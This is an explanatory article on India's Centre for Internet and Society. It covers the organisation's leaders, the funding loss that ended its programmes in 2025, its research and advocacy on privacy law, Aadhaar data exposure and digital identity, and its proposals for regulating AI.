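# The leaders of India's Centre for Internet and Society and their positions on AI and data governance

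## What CIS was, who led it and why its work stopped in 2025

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) was an Indian non-profit that researched how the internet and digital technology affect people's rights, and tried to influence Indian policy on these issues. It reportedly stopped all its programme work on 1 May 2025. The Sunil Abraham Project, a biographical website about CIS's first director, gives this date on its page *Centre for Internet and Society*, which reports a notice on CIS's own site. By then CIS had lost the registration that Indian non-profits need to receive money from abroad.

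CIS began in 2008 in Bangalore, now Bengaluru, and later opened a second office in Delhi. Its known executive directors were Sunil Abraham, Amber Sinha and Tanveer Hasan A K. It has no connection with the centre of the same name at Stanford University.

CIS worked on accessibility for disabled people, copyright and open knowledge, telecoms, privacy, cybersecurity and, later, AI. By May 2025 its website had more than 1,300 articles on internet governance alone, many of them about the Indian state's digital systems and laws. For years CIS criticised Aadhaar, the national identity system, notably in a 2017 report. Aadhaar gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, and a government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), runs it. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on data protection and AI policy.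 The government puts India's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act), into effect through rules. In March 2025, two months before its work reportedly stopped, CIS published official submissions on the draft rules and on a government report about AI governance guidelines.

### The founding

CIS registered as a society in the state of Karnataka on 4 July 2008. Seven people signed its founding legal document, the memorandum of association. Abraham, a 35-year-old engineer, signed as president; the researcher Achal Prabhala as vice-president; the lawyer Lawrence Liang as secretary; and the researcher Nishant Shah as treasurer. The other three were the social worker Atul Ramchandra, the retired scientist Subbiah Arunachalam of Chennai, and Vibodh Parthasarathi of New Delhi.

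Liang had the idea for the centre, and Anurag Dikshit, an Indian billionaire and philanthropist, provided the first money. Newspaper profiles of Abraham give Dikshit the larger role. *Worldwide Webmaster* (Madhukar 2014) traced CIS to Dikshit's decision to invest $1 million. In a profile from The Hindu that CIS kept on its website, Dikshit decides to set up the centre and Abraham takes on the job. These accounts are compatible, since Liang could have had the idea and Dikshit could have decided to fund it.

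Abraham managed a United Nations network from 2004 to 2007 that promoted open-source software (which anyone may inspect, use and change) in Asia and the Pacific. Before that, he co-founded Mahiti, a company that built websites and other software for non-profits. "I cut my policy teeth in the UN," he told The Hindu, and said he had learnt there to work with governments.

CIS set out its purpose in a concept note of July 2008 (Centre for Internet and Society, 2008). It estimated that the internet reached 13.9 percent of the world's population, most of them in rich regions such as North America and Europe. CIS objected that existing internet policy organisations had an American and European outlook, and named the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and Harvard's Berkman Centre. It proposed an independent institution that would study internet policy from the citizen's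 side, under the conditions of India and the developing world. It planned scholarships, fellowships, publications and policy advocacy.

CIS's more specific aims, set out in its memorandum, were to educate the public "from a citizen and consumer perspective", to improve the knowledge of policymakers in government, business and the voluntary sector, and to carry out or commission research. The listed research topics included censorship, surveillance, free software, open standards and intellectual property, but not AI. Teaching policymakers was an aim from the start, which helps explain why CIS later put so much work into submissions to ministries.

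In October 2008 CIS told prospective researchers that its offices were in Bangalore for the time being. It celebrated its fifth anniversary in both Bangalore and Delhi in May 2013. Its staff page later listed both cities as its bases but gave no opening date for the Delhi office.

### The directors

Abraham ran CIS for its first eleven years. The Sunil Abraham Project's biography of him lists him as executive director from May 2008 to November 2019, but the same website's page on CIS dates his departure to mid-2019. Neither page explains the difference. He became a professor at ArtEZ University of the Arts in the Netherlands in October 2019, so he may have handed over the daily work some months before he formally left. In 2020 he became a public policy director at Facebook, now Meta, in India, as The News Minute's *Facebook hires Sunil Abraham as public policy director* reported.

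News outlets reported Sinha's appointment as his successor in March 2020. Neither man's biography names a director for the gap between their tenures, which lasted at least four months and perhaps eight or nine. Sinha stayed until June 2022, according to the OECD's contributor biography, *Amber Sinha*, and led programmes on privacy, identity, AI and free speech. As a Mozilla Foundation fellow, he has since studied algorithmic transparency, meaning duties to disclose or explain how an automated system reaches decisions about people. He has also held a post at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. Some outdated web pages still call him CIS's executive director.

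The last director on record is Tanveer Hasan A K, listed in that post in Krishna's *CIS Team*, a staff page last modified on 28 June 2024. The page gives no starting date, so it is unclear whether Hasan took over directly from Sinha or someone else filled in after June 2022. Hasan came from CIS's open knowledge work rather than its work on privacy or AI. Hasan had earlier managed CIS's Access to Knowledge programme, which supported Wikipedia and its sister projects in India, and worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs those projects.

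According to the staff page, CIS had 28 staff and two non-resident fellows near the end. Six of the 28 worked on the Wikimedia programme and five in administration and finance. Most of the others were researchers, whose subjects included data protection, AI, copyright and the working conditions of people who find jobs through apps.

### Foreign money and the loss of registration

CIS had some wealthy Indian backers. Dikshit was still giving in 2014, and so was Rohini Nilekani, whose husband Nandan Nilekani was the architect of the identity system Aadhaar. FactorDaily counted her among CIS's top donors and noted the irony, given how publicly Abraham criticised Aadhaar. Her support makes it less likely that funders dictated CIS's position on the system.

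Much of CIS's project money came from abroad. The Sunil Abraham Project's *Centre for Internet and Society: Annual Report 2008–09* records that the Ford Foundation and the Asia Scholarship Foundation paid for an early project. In 2012 the Wikimedia Foundation awarded CIS 11 million rupees, then about $200,000, for the first year of a two-year programme. The Mozilla Foundation sponsored a study of open-source software in Indian government applications. The study came out in March 2025, weeks before CIS stopped work.

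Policy research had few comparable sources of money inside India. Large Indian companies must by law spend part of their profits on social causes, but the law lists the causes, such as health, education and sanitation, and research on surveillance or data protection does not fit easily under them. A company that depends on government licences or contracts also has a reason to avoid funding a critic of the government. CIS did have paperwork for corporate donations. Bas's *Certificates*, a page of official documents on CIS's website, has an entry for an approval letter of this kind, last modified in December 2024. Any such donations CIS received were not enough to keep the programmes going.

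Under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010 (FCRA), which the Ministry of Home Affairs administers, a non-profit may accept foreign money only if it has registered or obtained prior permission. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, a registration lasts five years, and the authorities may refuse to renew it on several grounds.

It also cannot get the money through an intermediary. Since 2020 the Act has barred organisations from passing foreign funds to one another, even if both are registered, as The Caravan's *Guilt by Association* (2026) describes. Before that, large Indian charities often took in foreign grants and shared them among smaller groups. The 2020 amendments also cut the share of foreign money that an organisation may spend on administration from 50 to 20 percent.

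CIS had renewed its FCRA registration at least once, since its certificates page lists a renewal certificate from August 2022. A later application failed. *India cut off from Wiki money*, by Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues in The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, is the best account of what followed. It gives dates for the effects of the refusal but not for the refusal itself. On 7 April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation cited "recent regulatory changes in India" as the reason for the cancellation of a grant to CIS for WikiConference India, a gathering of Wikipedia contributors planned for Kochi that September.

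Two days later, on 9 April, CIS announced a halt to the Access to Knowledge programme, whose staff had trained Wikipedia editors and answered requests for support from all over India. The programme relied on Wikimedia Foundation grants that CIS could no longer accept. CIS said the team was "actively exploring possible solutions". The halt left India without any major Wikimedia programme, since the movement had withdrawn recognition from its official Indian chapter in 2019. Three weeks after the announcement, the rest of CIS's programmes stopped. The timing suggests that its research also depended on foreign grants, though CIS cited only "regulatory changes" in its notice, according to The Sunil Abraham Project.

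Bluerasberry and colleagues found no public information about why the government refused the renewal. They mention other conflicts over Wikipedia in India at the time, including the news agency Asian News International's court case against the Wikimedia Foundation, but report nothing linking these to CIS's application.

CIS's loss of its registration is weak evidence of a motive, because so many organisations have lost theirs. Human Rights Watch (2026) and seven other rights groups report 22,498 cancellations over the past decade and say that 27.7 percent of registered organisations remain active. They argue that the government has singled out many organisations for their human rights work, and they name the Centre for Policy Research, a prominent Delhi think tank, among those affected. The ministry responds to such criticism by saying that it can reasonably expect organisations to comply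 with the law. The rights groups do not name CIS among their examples, and without a stated reason for the loss, its case is not evidence for either side.

### After May 2025

CIS's home page, last modified on 24 May 2025, has a banner image named "Website_Notice_2705". The image is probably the notice that The Sunil Abraham Project describes, but its wording is known only second-hand.

CIS published at least one work after the stop date, a brief by its researchers Chetna V M and Chiara Furtado on social protection for platform workers (drivers, couriers and others who get their work through apps). CIS's blog dates the brief to 31 May 2025, while its site feed lists it under 18 June. The researchers had most likely done the work before May. In April 2026 the brief was still the newest item in the feed. CIS may still exist as a legal entity. Its memorandum has separate provisions for dissolving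 the society, and The Sunil Abraham Project reports only the end of its programmes.

CIS would now find it harder to return to foreign funding. On 22 June 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs changed the FCRA rules so that organisations may use foreign money only for a fixed list of religious, cultural, economic, educational and social activities. Organisations already registered have a year to adapt. Human Rights Watch and the other groups say the list in effect excludes policy research, which was most of what CIS did outside its Wikimedia programme.

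The government also wants to amend the Act. Its bill would create an authority to supervise, manage and dispose of the foreign contributions and assets of organisations that are no longer registered, including those that, like CIS, failed to get their registration renewed. Both houses of parliament sent the bill to a joint committee on 12 August 2026 amid opposition protests. The Congress politician KC Venugopal said that the bill targeted minorities and non-profits, while the parliamentary affairs minister, Kiren Rijiju, denied that it was aimed at any minority, according to The New Indian Express' *FCRA Bill referred to JPC amid din in both Houses* (2026). The government will probably take the bill up in the winter session, which should begin on 21 December, according to Nagaland Post's *FCRA Bill likely in Winter session* (2026).

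## Privacy law, Aadhaar and surveillance

CIS started researching privacy in 2010, thirteen years before India passed a general data protection law. It helped draft such a law, documented how government departments exposed people's data, and argued in public about how a state should identify its residents. Official committees and researchers abroad took up some of its ideas, but the data protection rules the government adopted in 2025 show little sign of them.

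### The 2012 expert group

The Planning Commission, then the government's economic planning body, appointed a group of experts to do preparatory work for a privacy law. A. P. Shah, a former chief justice of the Delhi High Court, chaired the group. The official order, which the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) posted on its website, lists twelve members. CIS's seat went to Pranesh Prakash, a programme manager, rather than to Abraham. The other members included R. S. Sharma, the director general of UIDAI, and the heads of two technology industry bodies.

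The order directed the group to study other countries' privacy laws, analyse in depth how the government's programmes affected privacy, and suggest content for a bill. The group met seven times between January and September 2012 and submitted its report on 16 October, as a minister told the Parliament of India.

Hickok (2012) explained the proposals on CIS's behalf in *Q&A to the Report of the Group of Experts on Privacy*. The law would apply to both the government and companies and rest on nine principles. People would have the right to know what data an organisation was collecting and why, to withdraw their consent, and to see and correct their records. Privacy commissioners would investigate complaints and impose fines. An industry could write its own standards, but only with a commissioner's approval.

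The group did not carry out its second task. The Planning Commission's *Report of the Group of Experts on Privacy* acknowledges that the members made no in-depth analysis of government programmes. This was a serious gap, because the report lists Aadhaar first among the programmes that had raised privacy concerns.

Surveillance was the other weak point. According to DNA's *Experts committee moots law to protect privacy*, several members argued unsuccessfully that the law should cover the intelligence agencies, which may legally tap phones and intercept emails. The group instead recommended an exception for national security. Hickok stressed that this was not a blanket exception, since the government would still have to meet tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

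When a government privacy bill leaked in 2014, the Centre for Internet and Society compared it with the Shah report's recommendations and found that the bill included the report's nine principles and a constitutional basis for the right to privacy. The bill never became law. In 2017 the government set up a new committee on data protection, and both the government and the Supreme Court accepted the Shah report as its "conceptual foundation", The Hindu reported.

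The group had recommended that a privacy law not restrict the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request government records, but in November 2025 the government brought into force a provision of the DPDP Act that does. Officials may now withhold personal information about public servants even where disclosure would serve a larger public interest, according to Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*.

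### CIS's own privacy bill

In early 2013, without waiting for the government to act on the Shah report, CIS produced a complete draft law, the Privacy (Protection) Bill, which it called a citizen's version. According to CIS, Bhairav Acharya wrote the text as part of a project with the British group Privacy International and IDRC, a Canadian development funder.

The bill covered surveillance as well as data protection. Acharya (2014) described three parts in *Open Call for Comments*. The first regulated how companies and the state collect, store, transfer and destroy personal data. The second set conditions and procedures for intercepting communications and specified which authorities could do it. The third dealt with other forms of surveillance, including the use of informants, location data and financial records. CIS was thus proposing legal limits on surveillance, which the Shah group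 had largely handled through an exception.

CIS took the draft to a series of public meetings with FICCI, a business federation, and the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, and amended it after meetings in Delhi, Bangalore and Chennai. In *The Private Citizen*, an article under his own name, Abraham added his own commercial argument for a privacy law to the civil liberties one. He expected the European Union to recognise Indian data protection as adequate once a law was in place, which would save Indian outsourcing companies time and money when they handled Europeans' data.

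In February 2014 CIS was still collecting comments on the bill and planned to submit it to the Department of Personnel and Training, which was responsible for the government's own draft. Parliament never enacted CIS's version. A group of lawyers drew on it for a citizens' privacy bill in 2018, according to BloombergQuint's *Citizens' Draft Privacy Bill Seeks To Revolutionise Data Collection, Storage In India*, but that bill did not become law either.

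### Comments on the draft DPDP Rules

By 2025 India had a data protection law, and the dispute had moved to its detailed rules. MeitY published draft rules on 3 January 2025. CIS published its official submission, *Comments and feedback to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* (Bedi, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), on its website on 6 March. MeitY issued the final rules that November.

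CIS commented on nine of the draft rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) do not address CIS's main objections to seven of them, as the table shows. Some rules are numbered differently in the final version.

| Subject (draft rule) | CIS's objection or request | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to people about the use of their data (3) | Set a deadline for notifying people whose data an organisation already held. Clarify whether the notice must stand alone. Act against deceptive design. | No deadline, the same wording on the notice, and nothing on deceptive design |
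| Consent managers, services through which people give and withdraw consent (4) | Explain how an organisation learns that someone uses such a service, and when it may bypass it. | No explanation |
| Security (6) | Cite the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 as an example. | No mention of it |
| Data breaches (7) | Require organisations to tell individuals only about serious breaches, and to limit the damage. | Organisations must tell every affected person. They must report any measures against the damage, but the rule does not oblige them to take any. |
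| Children's data (10) | Parental checks assume digital skills and may lead platforms to verify every user's age. Write a separate law for children. | Parental checks remain |
| Organisations with extra duties, called significant data fiduciaries (12, now 13) | State who they are and how detailed their yearly assessments and audits must be. | Neither point settled |
| Research exemption (15, now 16) | Stop company laboratories from using it for private research, for example by requiring publication. | No such condition |

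CIS worried that companies would have to notify people of data breaches that could not harm them. The government refused its request on this point, which left individuals with more protection than CIS had sought. Several of CIS's other requests would also have helped businesses, especially small ones, by making their obligations more specific.

The rule on sending data abroad partly changed in CIS's direction. The Act lets companies send personal data to any country that the government has not restricted. CIS argued that the draft reversed this and in effect created a list of permitted countries, which would exceed the government's powers under the Act. That reading was doubtful, since the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025, published for public consultation* (2025) contained no such list, but allowed the government to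 set conditions for making data available to foreign states. The final rule starts by stating that companies may transfer data abroad, which makes CIS's reading harder to defend. It keeps those conditions and the phrase "any foreign State", which CIS had called ambiguous.

The most serious objection from the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) concerned the government's own access to data. Draft rule 22 allowed the government to demand information from companies for purposes listed in a schedule, and to forbid them to disclose the demand where disclosure might harm national security. In its submission, CIS called this an "omnibus" power without the safeguards of necessity and proportionality. It cited Puttaswamy, the 2017 case in which the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. CIS pointed out that the section of the Act on which the rule is based does not mention secrecy,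 and asked for a supervisory body to review any secrecy order.

The final version, now rule 23, keeps the power and adds no one to supervise its use. One of its listed purposes is the state's use of personal data to perform "any function under any law", which is very wide. The secrecy clause is now more explicit and lets the government forbid a company from telling a person that it has handed over their data. The national security condition remains.

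This power is more useful to the state because the final rules also require organisations to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, for the same listed purposes. In an example from the rules, an online bookshop must keep a customer's order details for that year even if the customer deletes the account. SFLC.in's *Initial Comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* noted that the draft had no such general duty. CIS had complained that the draft weakened the principle of keeping data to a minimum, and the final rules weaken it further.

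Like CIS, other participants in the consultation got little of what they wanted. The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, counted 6,915 inputs. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, in *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules* (2025), found the substance of the rules largely unchanged from the draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in a statement on NewsClick that the rules reflected little of the feedback from civil society. MeitY had promised not to attribute comments publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether CIS influenced the changes that were made.

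Most of the rules have yet to take effect. The provisions that set up the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect at once, and those on consent managers were due to follow a year later, in November 2026. The main duties on companies and the government's power to demand information start in May 2027. Economic Laws Practice's *Power of the Central Government to call for information under the DPDP Act* (2026) still gave that date in June 2026.

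### Aadhaar numbers on government websites

CIS's best-known investigation examined data that the government itself had put online. *Information Security Practices of Aadhaar (or lack thereof)* (Sinha and Kodali, 2017), published on 1 May 2017, described four government portals that displayed Aadhaar numbers together with financial details. Sinha, who later became CIS's director, was then a researcher there.

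Two of the portals were national and came under the Ministry of Rural Development. One served a pension and social assistance programme, and the other served a scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. The state of Andhra Pradesh ran the other two, one for payments under the same work scheme and one for Chandranna Bima, an insurance scheme for informal workers.

Sinha and Kodali followed links from each portal's public dashboard through states and districts to lists for single villages. On the national work scheme's portal, these lists included workers' Aadhaar numbers, bank or post office account numbers and days worked. The insurance portal had a page for each person, with details such as caste, mobile number and nominee's name. Sinha and Kodali took screenshots, recorded their screens, and used a program to copy the websites to see what search engines could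 have indexed.

Some portals masked part of the data ineffectively. The insurance portal masked the first five digits of each Aadhaar number on the page but also published database files with the numbers unmasked. Other sites masked the first four digits or the middle ones, so anyone who combined several sources might have reconstructed full numbers. On the pension portal, a visitor could see unmasked details without a password by changing "nologin" to "login" in a page's web address. The portal also offered beneficiaries' details, including Aadhaar numbers, as downloads.

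The estimate that made headlines was 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers. Sinha and Kodali did not count individual records. They relied on totals that the portals published about themselves:

| Portal | Published total |
|---|---|
| National work scheme | 109,641,502 Aadhaar numbers |
| National pensions | 15,942,083 Aadhaar numbers |
| Andhra Pradesh insurance | 20,565,453 registered workers |
| Andhra Pradesh work scheme | 11,299,803 Aadhaar numbers |

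The two national totals add up to 125.6 million, and all four to 157.4 million. The published estimate lies between these sums, but Sinha and Kodali did not explain how they reached it. They probably allowed for overlap, since workers in Andhra Pradesh could appear in both state and national records. Their second estimate, about 100 million bank account numbers, is easier to reconstruct because the two national portals listed 101 million bank and post office accounts linked to Aadhaar numbers.

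These figures measure how many numbers the portals held, and so roughly how many they may have exposed. They do not show that every number was visible, that each belonged to a different person, or that anyone used the data for fraud. Sinha and Kodali also suggested that the true total could approach 230 million, the number of people receiving benefits through Aadhaar, if many other schemes, which they had not examined, handled data just as carelessly.

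UIDAI first said that nobody had breached its own database, according to Firstpost's *Aadhaar numbers of 135 mn Indians may have leaked, claims CIS report*. In mid-May it wrote to CIS, treating the findings as possible evidence of a crime. It asked how much data CIS had downloaded, who else had the data and which computers held it, so that investigators could examine them, according to Millennium Post's *UIDAI puts posers to CIS over Aadhaar data leak claim* (2017). The letter cited laws with penalties of up to ten years in prison and gave CIS until 30 May to answer. Scroll reported that UIDAI had previously filed complaints against a journalist and the head of a think tank who had pointed out flaws in the system.

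UIDAI's specific accusation was that only a hacker or someone with authorised login details could have obtained the data from the pension portal, Singh (2017) reported in *Provide hacker details, outfit that claimed data leak told*. UIDAI also maintained that the exposure posed no real threat, because nobody could misuse an Aadhaar number without the owner's biometrics. It accepted that government websites needed better security.

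CIS had published a clarification on 16 May, around the time UIDAI sent its letter. It agreed that nobody had breached the central database and pointed out that the report had never claimed otherwise. It also replaced the word "leak", which the report had used 22 times, with "public disclosure", because the departments had published the data deliberately. The change was mostly one of wording, since the original report had already explained that these were not leaks of confidential data, but the press presented it as a retreat.

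CIS denied any hacking. It said its researchers had opened pages that the government had put online without access controls and that search engines had indexed. It also said that it had notified the departments and UIDAI before publication, and that all the data were offline or masked by the time the report came out. The report, however, stated that a number of portals had removed the data and referred to others that "continue to host" them.

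UIDAI had a point about the pension portal, where the word "login" in the address suggests that the department meant to restrict the unmasked pages. But changing one word in an address is a very weak form of intrusion, and the portal's own download option apparently gave out the same numbers. CIS's account is more convincing for the other three portals, about which UIDAI made no comparable claim. CIS left one of UIDAI's fair questions open, because neither it nor Sinha and Kodali said how much data the two had kept. They wrote that they had downloaded only enough to demonstrate the problem, but they had also copied the websites.

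The report's main concern was fraud by deception, which UIDAI's reassurance about biometrics did not address. A caller who knows someone's Aadhaar number, bank account and phone number can pose convincingly as the bank and ask for a password, without needing a fingerprint. Sinha and Kodali blamed UIDAI for encouraging departments to add Aadhaar numbers to their databases without setting security standards. The law already prohibited publishing the numbers, but they thought a prohibition alone could not protect data on this scale.

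### The case for Aadhaar and the 2018 ruling

The government defended Aadhaar mainly as a way to get welfare payments to the right people. If each person has only one number, tied to their biometrics, nobody should be able to claim a benefit twice under different names, and the state can pay people's bank accounts directly, without middlemen who take a cut. By 2017 the government was making direct payments under 138 schemes run by 27 ministries.

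CIS's researchers did not dispute those aims, and Sinha and Kodali accepted that Aadhaar could make payments simpler. But they doubted that the system was secure enough for payments, and noted that the government had blacklisted 34,000 operators for helping to create fake Aadhaar numbers. *Lessons from Aadhaar* (2019), a paper for a commission based at Oxford University, treated the programme as an example for other countries but said India had not dealt adequately with data security, fear of surveillance and the system's legal basis.

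In September 2018 a Supreme Court majority upheld Aadhaar's use for welfare benefits but broadly struck down its use by private companies. Bhandari, Trikanad and Sinha write in *Governing ID* that the judges were concerned about companies profiling people and commercially exploiting their biometric and personal information. The ruling gave CIS and other critics a limit on Aadhaar's use but left the central biometric database in place. The government soon sought to restore voluntary private use through an ordinance and an amendment in 2019, and lawyers disagreed on whether this was compatible with the judgment.

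Abraham had campaigned against Aadhaar in his own name. In March 2017 he published an article in the newspaper Business Line giving eleven reasons why the system was insecure. Sinha and Kodali cited it to support their warning that the harm from exposed Aadhaar data is not entirely reversible.

### Tests for digital identity systems

After the ruling, CIS moved from criticising Aadhaar to setting standards for all digital identity systems. In April 2019, researchers began studying which uses of a digital identity are appropriate. Trikanad (2020) explained in *Governing ID*, a March 2020 blog post, that they soon concluded the answer depended on how a system is designed and governed. Sinha, who became executive director around that time, wrote the resulting tests with two co-authors, and Abraham reviewed them. Omidyar Network, the investment and grant-making firm of eBay's founder, funded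 the project.

The tests fall into three groups. Rule-of-law tests examine the legislation behind a system, rights-based tests examine its effect on people's rights, and risk-based tests examine how well it is prepared for possible harms. Under the rule-of-law tests, Parliament must have passed a law for the system, since an executive order meets this requirement only in limited ways. The law must have a legitimate aim, which the state has to prove. The law must also name who may use the identity and for what purposes, so that officials cannot later extend its use to something unrelated, such as surveillance.

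People must be able to find out whenever someone uses their identity, correct their records and get a hearing before the state cuts off a benefit. An agency that suffers a data breach must tell affected residents as soon as it happens. CIS's 2025 comments were more lenient on companies on this point.

Bhandari and her co-authors wrote that biometrics should "ideally not be a part" of a digital identity system, because a person cannot replace a stolen fingerprint as they would a password. They did not make this an absolute condition. They said a legislature should consider whether details such as name and address would be enough, and whether the system needs to store data centrally or for a long time.

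Research ICT Africa and CIS applied the tests to African identity systems in a joint project. Research ICT Africa's *Testing, 1-2-3* (2021) came out of that project and also presented Bhandari's analysis of Aadhaar. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, used the tests as one of two frameworks for its own report.

Open Government Partnership's *An Evaluation Framework for Digital ID* pointed to a similar idea in a Kenyan court ruling that halted the country's new biometric identity system until the state had an "appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". That requirement resembles CIS's demand for a proper law, but it is not evidence that the judges used the tests. The tests came a decade after Aadhaar began, when the Indian government had already built the system around a central biometric database and linked it to welfare payments nationwide.

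## How CIS studied AI and what rules it proposed

CIS began studying AI in 2017, when Indian officials were enthusiastic about AI but had made little use of it. Over the next eight years, its staff surveyed how hospitals, ministries and companies used AI, and recommended rules. They usually argued that the rules should depend on who uses a system and whom it can harm, and did not press for one general AI law. For most of this time, the government preferred to rely on existing laws. In October 2026, more than a year after CIS reportedly stopped its programmes, the IT minister said that AI needed a law.

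### The sector studies of 2018

CIS planned a series of reports on AI in Indian health care, manufacturing, government and finance. Google India paid for the research, according to CIS's *Artificial Intelligence in India*. Each report covered how the sector used AI, who developed and regulated it, its actual and potential effects, and the difficulties policymakers faced. CIS presented the reports as drafts. In June 2018 it removed the interview quotes from the finance report because it was still confirming them.

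*Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Industry in India*, by Paul, Hickok, Amber Sinha and a fourth author, draws on news items, company websites, academic articles, industry reports, interviews and a roundtable. It sorts products by function. Descriptive AI finds patterns in existing data, such as fractures in scans. Predictive AI estimates what will happen, such as which patients are most urgent, and prescriptive AI also suggests treatments. The researchers thought descriptive AI was the most widely used, and they found that developers often complained of a lack of clean, representative data.

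They also concluded that AI seemed to be reducing economic disparities in health care, because most projects aimed to reach rural areas and poorer patients. This evidence was too weak, since a company's stated aim does not show who received care or whether it helped them. They relied on one interview with a doctor for the three categories and for the claim about descriptive AI.

In September 2018, Basu and Hickok published *Artificial Intelligence in the Governance Sector in India*, which covered policing, education, defence, the courts and general administration. They found that AI was mostly still "on the horizon", because the government lacked the money, infrastructure and skills to match its enthusiasm. Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka were ahead of other states, and private companies supplied most of the technology.

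Policing had gone further with AI than most areas. Delhi's police were combining emergency helpline calls with satellite images to find clusters of crime, which they mapped every 15 days. But Basu and Hickok took their information about India from press releases, media briefings and newspapers, which are better evidence of what officials planned than of what their systems did. They repeated a 2017 forecast that five states would have predictive policing by March 2018. They published six months after that date but did not check whether the forecast had come true.

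They recommended assessing an algorithm's impact, setting standards for explaining its decisions, and giving people a way to seek redress. They wanted different rules for different parts of government rather than a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

In *AI in India* (2018), Sinha, Hickok and Basu used the sector research to propose policies, many of which would have helped Indian developers. India had few good public datasets, so start-ups often built prototypes with American or European data and then had to retrain the products for Indian users. The three researchers wanted the government to publish more of its own data and to look for ways to give developers access to companies' data without exposing personal information. They put accuracy ahead of quantity and did not want better access to depend on centralised data stores. They also warned that broad patents on algorithms could shut out small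 companies.

CIS also responded to the 2018 national AI strategy from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. In its response, *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, CIS objected that the strategy left out defence, even though India was chairing international talks on autonomous weapons that year. CIS also found nothing in the strategy on how AI could help disabled people, a subject that an earlier government task force had made one of its ten priorities.

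Sinha wrote these texts before he became executive director in 2020, so they record his views as a researcher. No text of his own on AI from his time as director has been found.

### Abraham's "full-spectrum" draft

Abraham took the idea of varied rules much further in a working draft he presented in Delhi on 27 September 2019, near the end of his time as executive director. He wrote it with a CIS research team, but in his own name and not as an official CIS submission. He meant it as a "straw man" to start a more detailed discussion.

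In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham argued that some companies wanted people to believe that no law applied to AI, while some campaigners saw AI as a way for companies to escape the law and so demanded heavy rules for them. He thought both groups overlooked the differences between uses. For example, a company's use of AI may be harmless, while a government's may violate human rights. He therefore rejected both a single AI law and uniform principles, because either would regulate some uses too much and others too little. He proposed choosing the rules by asking who uses the AI, whom it affects and which of their rights are at stake.

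| Use of AI | Main rules Abraham proposed |
|---|---|
| Centralised mass surveillance by the state, including facial recognition | A complete ban |
| Other police uses | A person must act on each decision; internal audits; results that officials can reproduce and explain |
| Welfare and other public services | An official can override the system; open-source code and open training data |
| Private decisions in fields such as credit, housing, health, education and employment | Anti-discrimination law, privacy assessments, self-certification, and investigations where a regulator strongly suspects discrimination |
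| Physical products such as robots and drones | Off switches, safety standards, licences, and strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay for harm even if it was not careless |
| Social media, search and online marketplaces | User control over what the AI selects, links between competing services, and industry codes that an independent regulator approves |
| Entertainment and other passive media | Self-regulation |
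| Research | Ethics review, with yearly approval |

The rules are generally stricter where AI can do more harm. They require a person to take each decision when the police use AI, because that use can violate many rights. For film recommendations, which do little damage, they allow the industry to set its own standards. Abraham also thought that welfare offices handled too many cases for a person to approve each one without excessive burden, and that officials there had less power over citizens than the police.

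Under Abraham's scheme, the state may, for example, use an AI system to decide who receives a welfare benefit, but an official must follow what the system does and be able to overrule it. The main danger is that the system wrongly excludes some applicants. An applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to intervene, and can hold a specific official responsible for a wrongful refusal. The government publishes the code and training data so that outsiders can look for bias. The same duties apply if a private contractor runs the programme. A bank using similar software to decide on loans could keep its code and data secret, because Abraham accepted that companies need trade secrets to compete. It would instead have to assess privacy risks and certify that it complied with the law.

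The welfare rules have a serious privacy problem. Training data for such a system would probably include past applicants' records, and CIS had criticised government portals two years earlier for publishing welfare recipients' details. Abraham mentioned anonymisation elsewhere in the draft, but did not explain how the government could publish these records safely.

His treatment of the police is also inconsistent. He wanted to ban mass surveillance because he thought it impractical to give security agencies powerful technology and expect them to obey strict rules. Yet he relied on strict rules for other police uses, and for reasons of national security he replaced public scrutiny of the code with internal audits, which, by his own reasoning, security agencies are the least likely to carry out well.

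One of the draft's ideas came from an unpublished 2019 manuscript by Sinha on police use of sentiment analysis, software that judges emotions or opinions from text. He proposed that an AI system should give a readable explanation with each decision, so that the official can review the reasoning before acting. He called this "retrospective adequation" and later developed his views on algorithmic transparency in papers of his own.

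*AI* (Abraham, 2019), the poster for the draft, lists Google and Facebook as supporters, and Facebook hired Abraham the following year. This is a reason to read his proposals for lighter rules on companies with some caution. But he also proposed using competition law to make dominant social media companies open their services to rivals, which would have hurt Facebook.

### Health care data and education

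By mid-2024, Hasan was executive director and CIS was finishing its most substantial AI research. *AI for Healthcare* (Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues, 2024) examined where developers of medical AI in India get their data and whether anyone audits the systems. The other authors were Abhineet Nayyar, Chetna V M, Puthiya Purayil Sneha and Yatharth. A technology ethics centre run by the University of Notre Dame and IBM supported the work.

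The 2018 health study had relied mainly on published material. This time CIS had an outside agency survey 500 people online between January and April 2024: 150 medical professionals, 175 people from health care institutions and 175 from technology companies. CIS's researchers also interviewed 18 people, including doctors, developers, academics and officials.

About 44 percent of the medical professionals surveyed, and about the same share of the institutions, relied on open data from places such as the United States and Europe. CIS had reported the same dependence among start-ups in 2018. Interviewees worried that a system trained on those populations would misjudge Indian patients, but only 36 percent of the institutions checked their datasets for imbalances, compared with 70 percent of the technology companies.

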